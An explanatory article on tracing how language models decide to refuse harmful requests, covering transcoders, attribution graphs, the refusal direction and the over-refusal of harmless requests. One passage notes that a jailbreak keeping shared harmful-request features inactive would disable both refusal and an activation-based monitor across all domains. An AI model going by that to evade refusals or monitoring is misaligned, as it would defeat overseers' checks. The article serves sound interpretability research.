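# Tracing refusal circuits in language models with attribution graphs and the open-source circuit-tracer

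## Refusal, features and circuits: the background

Chat models such as Claude, Llama and Gemma refuse some requests. If someone asks how to build a bomb, the model usually replies with a sentence or two beginning "I cannot" or "I apologize". Developers train models to behave this way, but the steps inside the model that lead from the request to the first word of the refusal are much harder to observe than the refusal itself.

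An attribution graph maps those steps for one prompt. It shows which internal features, starting from which words of the request, pushed the model towards a given output word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the method. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and traced refusals among other behaviours. An open-source library, circuit-tracer, followed in May 2025 and builds such graphs for models whose weights anyone can download.

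### One request through a transformer

One request that Lindsey and colleagues traced was "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Claude refuses because the two chemicals together produce chloramine, a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either one alone.

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers wrap the user's message in a chat template, which adds tokens marking the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last position in this sequence, so any information that affects the prediction must first reach that position.

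A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model keeps one running vector per position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, it equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

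Every layer makes two additions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them as follows, leaving out details such as normalisation, with $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

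The attention term depends on all positions up to $i$ and is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each reading from the residual stream at some positions and writing to it at another. Each head computes where to read from (its attention pattern) separately from what information to move. Attribution graphs treat these patterns as fixed and trace only the information the heads move. This limit matters a lot for refusals. In the bleach example, attention has to bring "bleach" and "ammonia" together at one position, since neither word alone calls for a refusal.

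The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It passes the vector at that position through a set of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and adds the result back to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Once attention has brought information about both chemicals to the same position, an MLP layer can combine it to represent something that neither word contains, such as the presence of a toxic mixture.

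After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. For the bleach request, the first token it produces is "I". Because every layer only adds to the stream, the logit of "I" is a sum of contributions from the embedding and each layer if normalisation is held constant, so a researcher can measure how much each part contributed.

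### Why single neurons are hard to read

A natural next step is to list the neurons that contributed most and look up what each one responds to, but this works only for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at its own orientation. They also found a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no subtle property that these inputs shared.

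Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models contain many of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one by one. Learning that a neuron pushed the model towards "I" also explains very little if that neuron fires on both "bomb" and Korean text.

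The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, they interfere, and one active concept looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low if concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at any moment. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

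Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

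It is less certain how far this applies to large models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged about their toy networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each requiring a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model has to guess among the other three, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the four, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the second arrangement, even though nothing is in superposition. More hopefully for refusals, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) conjectures that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

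### Features and circuits

If neurons are the wrong units, the remedy is to look for better ones. Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction, that is, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Bricken and colleagues turned this into a procedure: they trained an auxiliary network to rewrite each vector of neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum over features,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

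Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero on most inputs, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's fixed direction, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. In the most closely studied run, a layer of 512 neurons yielded 4,096 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons.

Each feature in an attribution graph is a sparsely active unit, learned by an auxiliary model, that responds to a recognisable pattern and has a fixed effect when active. The auxiliary model is a transcoder, which imitates what an MLP layer does instead of re-describing its activity. A feature's label, such as "toxic gas", is a researcher's summary of the texts that activate the feature. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description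 after the fact.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude is asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate others that promote the word "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A refusal circuit would similarly run from a request to the opening of a refusal.

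### What counts as a refusal, and why its first token is useful

*SafeSteer* (2026) defines a refusal as a response that explicitly declines, sends the user to a professional or an authority without addressing the question, or lectures about safety or legality without giving a usable answer. Recognizing any of these requires reading the whole response, but an attribution graph starts from a single output token and works backwards. Tracing a refusal therefore requires one token that can represent the decision to refuse.

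The first token works well for this because refusals are formulaic. In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. Claude's developers fine-tuned it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues attribute back from the initial "I".

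*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their versions without safety training and found that the output probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue safely once its response opens with a refusal phrase. Measuring at the first token therefore captures much of what safety training changed.

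Researchers often widen the measure to a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens, such as "I" and "Sorry", and compare it with the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds:

$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t \; - \; \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

A total probability of 0.95 on refusal tokens gives a score of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, and a probability of 0.5 gives zero. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the score captures shifts towards refusal that are too small to change the response.

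The first-token score remains a proxy. A first token of "I" doesn't show why the model is declining. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude the harmless question of which sport an unknown person plays, it also began with "I apologize". The words that mark a refusal may also come later. In ten refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines, "sorry" is the third token and the verb of the refusal ("cannot", "can't" or "don't") begins only at the seventh. Some responses start by complying and turn into refusals a sentence later, which a first-token score misses.

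Scoring longer phrases does not remove the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the probability of "I can't", which opens about 88% of the refusals in its labelled data. On a balanced sample the score reached an AUROC of 0.764, so a randomly chosen refused prompt outscored a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, which catches more variety but leaves a graph with no single token to start from. For tracing, it is sensible to keep the first token and read full responses to check that it opens a refusal on the prompts in question.

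### The refusal direction

Before attribution graphs, the best-known finding about how refusal works inside language models was that a single direction in activation space strongly affected whether they refused. Arditi and colleagues identified this refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they strengthened it in Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, describing yoga as potentially dangerous. Later work has complicated this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

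Arditi and colleagues pooled harmful instructions from four datasets, so averaging largely removed whatever was specific to weapons or to fraud. The resulting direction still controlled refusals across a varied test set, which suggests that different refusals have something in common by the time the direction appears. The original result does not show which earlier computations produced the direction, or whether they were the same each time.

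### The question: one circuit or several

Suppose one user asks how to build a bomb and another asks for an email that will trick pensioners out of their savings. Claude may well begin both refusals with "I". The requests belong to different harm domains, weapons and fraud (others include cybercrime and self-harm), and the question is how much of the computation that produces the "I" is the same for both.

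Three kinds of feature could lie on the path from a request to a refusal. Harm-concept features respond to a particular dangerous subject, in ordinary text as well as in requests. Lindsey and colleagues mention one for backdoors in the context of hacking. Harmful-request features respond when a user asks for something harmful, across many subjects. Refusal features are near the output and make the words of a refusal more likely.

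The bomb request and the fraudulent email request might activate the same features from early on, which would suggest that the model computes a general harmfulness almost at once. They might instead activate separate harm-concept features first, then converge on common harmful-request features. Or they might share almost no features until the model produces the word "I". Some sharing at the very end is close to guaranteed because the refusals being compared all begin with that word, so evidence for a common mechanism has to come from further upstream, nearer to the request.

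If a model processes weapons and fraud requests through the same harmful-request features, safety training that strengthens the link between those features and refusal on weapons prompts should also strengthen refusals of fraud. If the model uses separate pathways, developers would have to cover each domain in the training data, and any domain they didn't think of would stay uncovered. These predictions are inferred from the circuit's structure and would need their own test, since training can also build a new pathway beside an existing one.

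Researchers are still working on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* targets this problem. Over-refusal could also arise in different places. A harm-concept feature for poisons might feed too strongly into refusal, so that the model refuses a question about the history of arsenic. That fault would stay within one domain. If shared harmful-request features activate too readily, over-refusal should appear in every domain together, and a correction aimed at chemistry questions could weaken refusals of fraud requests.

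If refusal depends on a few features shared across domains, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity could track those features and flag dangerous requests of every kind, including some that the model goes on to answer. Separate circuits would require a monitor for each domain. Shared features would be easier to monitor, but a jailbreak that kept them inactive would disable both the refusal and the monitor in every domain.

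## Transcoders: splitting MLP computation into features

To find out whether two refusals share features, a researcher first needs to know which features were active on each request. A transcoder identifies them for the MLP layers. It takes the same input vector as an MLP and estimates the MLP's output using thousands or millions of features.

The simplest version is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), with a separate transcoder for each MLP. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used such transcoders to look for planning in the Qwen-3 models. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the vector that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, the transcoder estimates the MLP's output in two steps:

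$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = f\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature, and the better the input lines up with that row's direction, the higher the feature's value. The function $f$ then sets low values to zero, which leaves a short list of active features $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature. The output is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

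A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, has the same two steps but tries to reproduce its own input instead of the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. This is awkward with SAEs because any path between features on either side of an MLP still runs through its neurons and their nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection changes with every input. A transcoder replaces the MLP in that path, and the direct connection from one feature's output vector to a later feature has a fixed strength. Transcoders may also be easier to interpret. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that a variant with an extra linear connection from input to output gave a better trade-off than SAEs between making features interpretable and preserving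 the model's predictions.

### Features that write to later layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. Ameisen and colleagues define it as follows:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

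JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The sum means that the estimate for layer 10, say, draws on features from layers 1 to 10. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to make two quantities small. The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the estimated and true MLP outputs, added up over the $L$ layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

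The second is a sparsity penalty, summed over the $N$ features in each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left( c \cdot \left\| \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

Here $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. Its norm times the activation $a_i^{\ell}$ measures the feature's total contribution to the model. The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero, then levels off at 1. It reaches 0.995 when its argument is 3, so doubling the contribution of an already strong feature barely increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant $c$ sets how quickly a feature's penalty levels off as its contribution grows, and $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and having fewer active features.

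Neither quantity refers to meaning. Researchers hope that sparse features will also be interpretable, and have to check afterwards whether they are.

### How closely a transcoder imitates the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features on a small 18-layer research model, and CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%.

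A harder test is to remove the MLPs and run the whole model on the CLT's estimates, so that errors in one layer feed into the next. In this test, the largest CLT for the 18-layer model produced the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives a figure of about 50% for complete replacement. However, the 18-layer model's test set contained only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. Results can be very different on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for transcoders on the smallest Qwen-3 model, using prompts from its own tasks.

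The first token of a refusal is often easy to predict. Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95, and this filter would usually have excluded a token predicted that confidently. The 50% match is therefore weak evidence of how well a CLT reproduces refusals. Attribution graphs compensate for the CLT's errors by adding the missing part of each MLP output back in for the prompt under study.

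CLTs did better than PLTs on this test, and both did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations removed. But *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder performed very similarly in an image-recognition transformer, and that both deteriorated when they replaced every layer at every position.

The comparison between transcoders and neurons has also become less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a single linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons matched the original model's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently has little effect on the model's output.

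Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, reading and writing in nearly the same directions. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up between 58% and 83% of all feature activity. The remaining features were less stable across training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with 32,000 features each from different random starting points, about 9,800 features in one had a close match in the other, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. Transcoders still have an advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

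Refusal features are near the output, so many of them may be copies of neurons. The instability matters more for comparing harm domains. If weapons and fraud requests both activate a feature that is not a copy of a neuron, it would be wise to repeat the comparison with a second transcoder before concluding that the model itself has that feature.

### When one feature replaces a chain of steps

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With PLTs, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a CLT, the whole path collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read and avoids a problem with PLTs, where a researcher loses the path if one layer's transcoder lacks a Copenhagen feature.

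Such repetition is also expected because, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks everything already in it. The model has to keep amplifying information to preserve it, and a CLT can represent all that amplification as one feature.

But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT reaches the right answer by a different mechanism.

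*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the training objective encourages such shortcuts. A version on the forum LessWrong describes a test on a hand-built two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks that both are true. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features recognized the four input combinations that make the answer true and wrote that answer directly into the second layer. PLTs trained on the same network did recover the second step.

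The sparsity penalty explains why. When a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, its concatenated decoder vector is only three times as long as the vector for one layer, because its length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. Nine separate features would incur up to nine times the penalty of one. Because tanh flattens at large values, the penalty on the single feature is lower still.

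This is harder to show in real language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in PLT graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

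The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about a single prompt. Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software license phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them on the license prompt made the model output "selling" instead. The CLT graph had no such features and looked like pure memorization. According to the LessWrong version, the CLT could still be right about this prompt, and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the PLTs. Different groups also trained the two sets of transcoders, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

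PLTs can also diverge from the mechanism they imitate, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes for a toy problem, computing absolute values. Ameisen and colleagues compared PLTs and CLTs by changing a feature and measuring how the effects spread through the original model and through the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 for CLTs (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. PLTs had broadly similar cosine scores, but errors built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

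The obvious fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. The LessWrong version proposes this as an untested idea, and one commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how activity was spread across layers.

This shortcut could hide steps that refusals share across harm domains. Suppose that features for bombs and features for fraud both activate the same harmful-request features, which then promote "I". A CLT could represent the bomb and fraud features as each writing directly to the late layers, so the graphs would show two separate circuits even though the model has a shared step. The collapse isn't always complete, since Lindsey and colleagues found harmful-request features in Claude with a CLT. Still, the absence of a shared feature in a CLT graph is weaker evidence of separate circuits than its presence is of a shared step.

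### How features get their labels

The features of a trained transcoder have numbers but no labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. Hanna and Ameisen look at the texts on which a feature is most active and at the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. They find these tokens by taking the dot product of the feature's decoder column with each token's unembedding vector. A high value means the feature raises that token's logit.

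Features in the early and late layers are usually the easiest to label, because early ones tend to respond to particular words and late ones tend to promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and researchers often need to look at their connections as well to label them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but found human labels more reliable.

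Even careful labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one feature, from text examples alone, as representing sums that end in 5. When they tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is one way of getting such a sum. They remark that the problem must be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". Labels for those features can't be tested as thoroughly, because there is no complete list of harmful requests.

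A feature may also do several things. One that the researchers grouped with Michael Jordan features was more active on the word "synergy". Conversely, a feature may be narrower than its label. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Features generally became more specific as the CLT grew.

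This complicates any count of shared features. A large transcoder might split one harmful-request feature into one for weapons and another for fraud, making two refusals appear to have less in common than they would with a smaller transcoder. Two features labeled "harmful request" may also respond to quite different requests. Measuring a feature's activation on prompts from every harm domain is a better test than comparing labels.

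### What it takes to train one

Most of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and applies it to Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 16 layers and about a billion parameters. The CLT has 65,536 features per layer. A feature in the first layer needs 16 decoder vectors, one in the second needs 15, and so on, for a total of roughly 18 billion decoder weights. PLTs with the same number of features would need about 2 billion.

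Training took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, using 300 million tokens of text. The CLT is trained on the input and output of every MLP for every token, which would have taken about 20 terabytes to store. Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them, although the rounding introduces an error of 12.5%. They also divided the features among the GPUs and, once few enough features were active, skipped the decoder vectors of inactive ones.

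The resulting CLTs, for GPT-2 and Llama, accounted for 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs. Training CLTs for larger models takes far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 3,844 for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. This makes it tempting to reuse an existing transcoder, even one trained for a different purpose.

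### The training text decides which features exist

Draye and colleagues trained their Llama CLT on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These pages mention bombs and fraud fairly often, but they rarely show an assistant declining a user's request for help with either. A transcoder has a limited number of features, so training is unlikely to produce one for such a rare pattern.

Lindsey and colleagues saw this effect. When they trained dictionaries (their term for sets of learned features) only on pretraining data, they found very few refusal features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

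The most detailed test, reported in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), compared two SAEs for the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used chatbot conversations. The researchers then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction from each SAE's features. A single feature from the chat SAE did about as well as 32 from the Pile SAE.

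The individual features differed in the same way. The chat SAE's top feature for this task fired on the template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE had a broader feature for references to harm, which often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The difference was barely visible in standard quality measures, with the two SAEs explaining 81% and 75% of the variance on chat data.

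Many available transcoders were trained on base models, meaning models before chat training. Using one on a chat model raises a second problem, because fine-tuning may have changed the MLP computation that the transcoder learned to imitate. Kissane and colleagues found that, for SAEs, the choice of model mattered less than the choice of training text. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. However, they tested only one small model, and the result may not carry over to transcoders, which have to predict the MLPs' outputs rather than just reconstruct activations as an SAE does.

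A graph from a base-model transcoder is therefore likely to be incomplete. It should include harm-concept features, because they are active in ordinary text, but it may lack harmful-request and refusal features. Their contribution would end up in the error nodes, which have no interpretation. The interpretable part of the graph would then consist mostly of domain-specific features, so refusals of weapons and fraud requests would look more separate than they are.

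Unusual requests can cause similar trouble even with a well-trained CLT. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the refusal features further on but could not trace what had activated them.

It may be possible to adapt an existing transcoder to a fine-tuned model instead of training a new one. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE from a model before fine-tuning and continued training it on the fine-tuned model or on the fine-tuning data. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead keeps the base model and learns sparse features for what fine-tuning changed in its MLPs. The base model disagreed with its reasoning-tuned version on the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. Adapters averaging 0.1 active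 features per token reduced this to 13.6%, and adapters averaging ten reduced it to 9.2%. If this also worked for safety training, it would separate the features that the training added from those the base model already had.

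## From features to a graph: edges, influence and pruning

Explaining a refusal requires knowing how the active features are connected as well as which ones are active. An attribution graph adds these connections. With roughly a hundred active features per token, a 20-token request produces about 2,000, and many may have little to do with whether the model declines. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph by rewriting the model for a single prompt and calculating how strongly each node affects each later one. They then discard the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

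### Rewriting the model for one prompt

A model that runs entirely on transcoder estimates often gives a different answer from the original, so a graph of it might explain the wrong output. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls such a model a full replacement model and contrasts it with a local replacement model, which corrects the transcoder's mistakes on one prompt.

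To build the local version, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records the input and output of every MLP. The transcoder then estimates each output from the recorded input. If the MLP at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ outputs $\mathbf{y}_i^{\ell}$ and the transcoder estimates $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{\ell}$, the error is

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}_i^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{\ell}$$

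The local replacement model adds this vector back to the estimate as a constant, so every layer outputs exactly what the original MLP did.

Attention layers and normalization still respond nonlinearly to their inputs, because attention layers compute their patterns with a softmax and normalization divides each residual vector by a number that depends on that vector. Hanna and Ameisen hold the attention patterns and the divisors at their recorded values.

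The rewritten model now matches the original exactly on this prompt, but the stored errors would be wrong on any other prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which closely matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

In return, the connections between features become linear, because only additions and fixed matrices lie between one feature's output and the next feature's input. If the first feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to the second feature's input doubles too. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function.

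### Four kinds of node

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the transcoder missed | No | Yes |
| Output logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

A feature active on both "bleach" and "ammonia" appears as two nodes, because its effects can differ by position. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because they are leftovers from a subtraction and the method doesn't explain what produced them, so a trace that reaches one stops there. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes these nodes as a key limitation of the approach.

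*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the most likely next tokens as outputs, stopping once they cover 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. A confident refusal may need only one token, since "I" alone can reach 95%.

Attention heads have no nodes in these graphs. Their effect is included in the edges, which show what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. Neuronpedia, an online platform for exploring such graphs, now also offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate attention nodes.

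### How to compute an edge

An edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$. When the source is a feature, the edge is its activation $a_s$ multiplied by a virtual weight $w_{s\to t}$:

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The weight is "virtual" because the model does not store it. It follows from what the source writes, how that output reaches the target, and what the target reads. In the simplest case, a PLT feature affects a later feature at the same position through the residual stream alone. The weight is then the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If the weight is 1.5 and the source's activation is 2, the edge is 3.

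Attention adds more routes. A head that reads from "ammonia" multiplies the vector there by a fixed matrix and by its attention weight, say 0.6, before writing the result at another position. Later heads can move it again. For a CLT, the calculation must also include every layer the source writes to before the target reads:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

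Here $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the source's layer and position, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are the target's. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ adds up all routes between the two locations through the residual stream and frozen attention heads. It excludes routes through MLPs, because those pass through other features and appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

The researcher can compute an edge without enumerating these routes. They place the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads from the residual stream, then run a backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, with the nonlinear parts frozen. This gives the target's sensitivity to anything written at each earlier location. The edge is the dot product of that sensitivity with the source's output. A feature's output is its activation times its decoder vector, and an embedding or error node's output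 is its stored vector.

One backward pass computes every edge into one target, so the full graph takes one pass per target. When the target is a logit, Hanna and Ameisen start the pass from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector. An edge into the logit for "I" therefore measures how much its source raises that logit relative to the average logit.

Because everything between features is linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up to its preactivation, the value it has before the activation function:

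$$h_t = \sum_{s} E_{s\to t}$$

Any bias terms in the transcoder add a further constant. The graph thus accounts for all of a feature's input on the prompt, with the unexplained part assigned to error nodes. Hanna and colleagues explain that, among earlier methods, removing features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each feature, while gradient approximations are faster but less accurate. The edges here are exact for the local replacement model, but that model may respond differently from the original when a feature changes.

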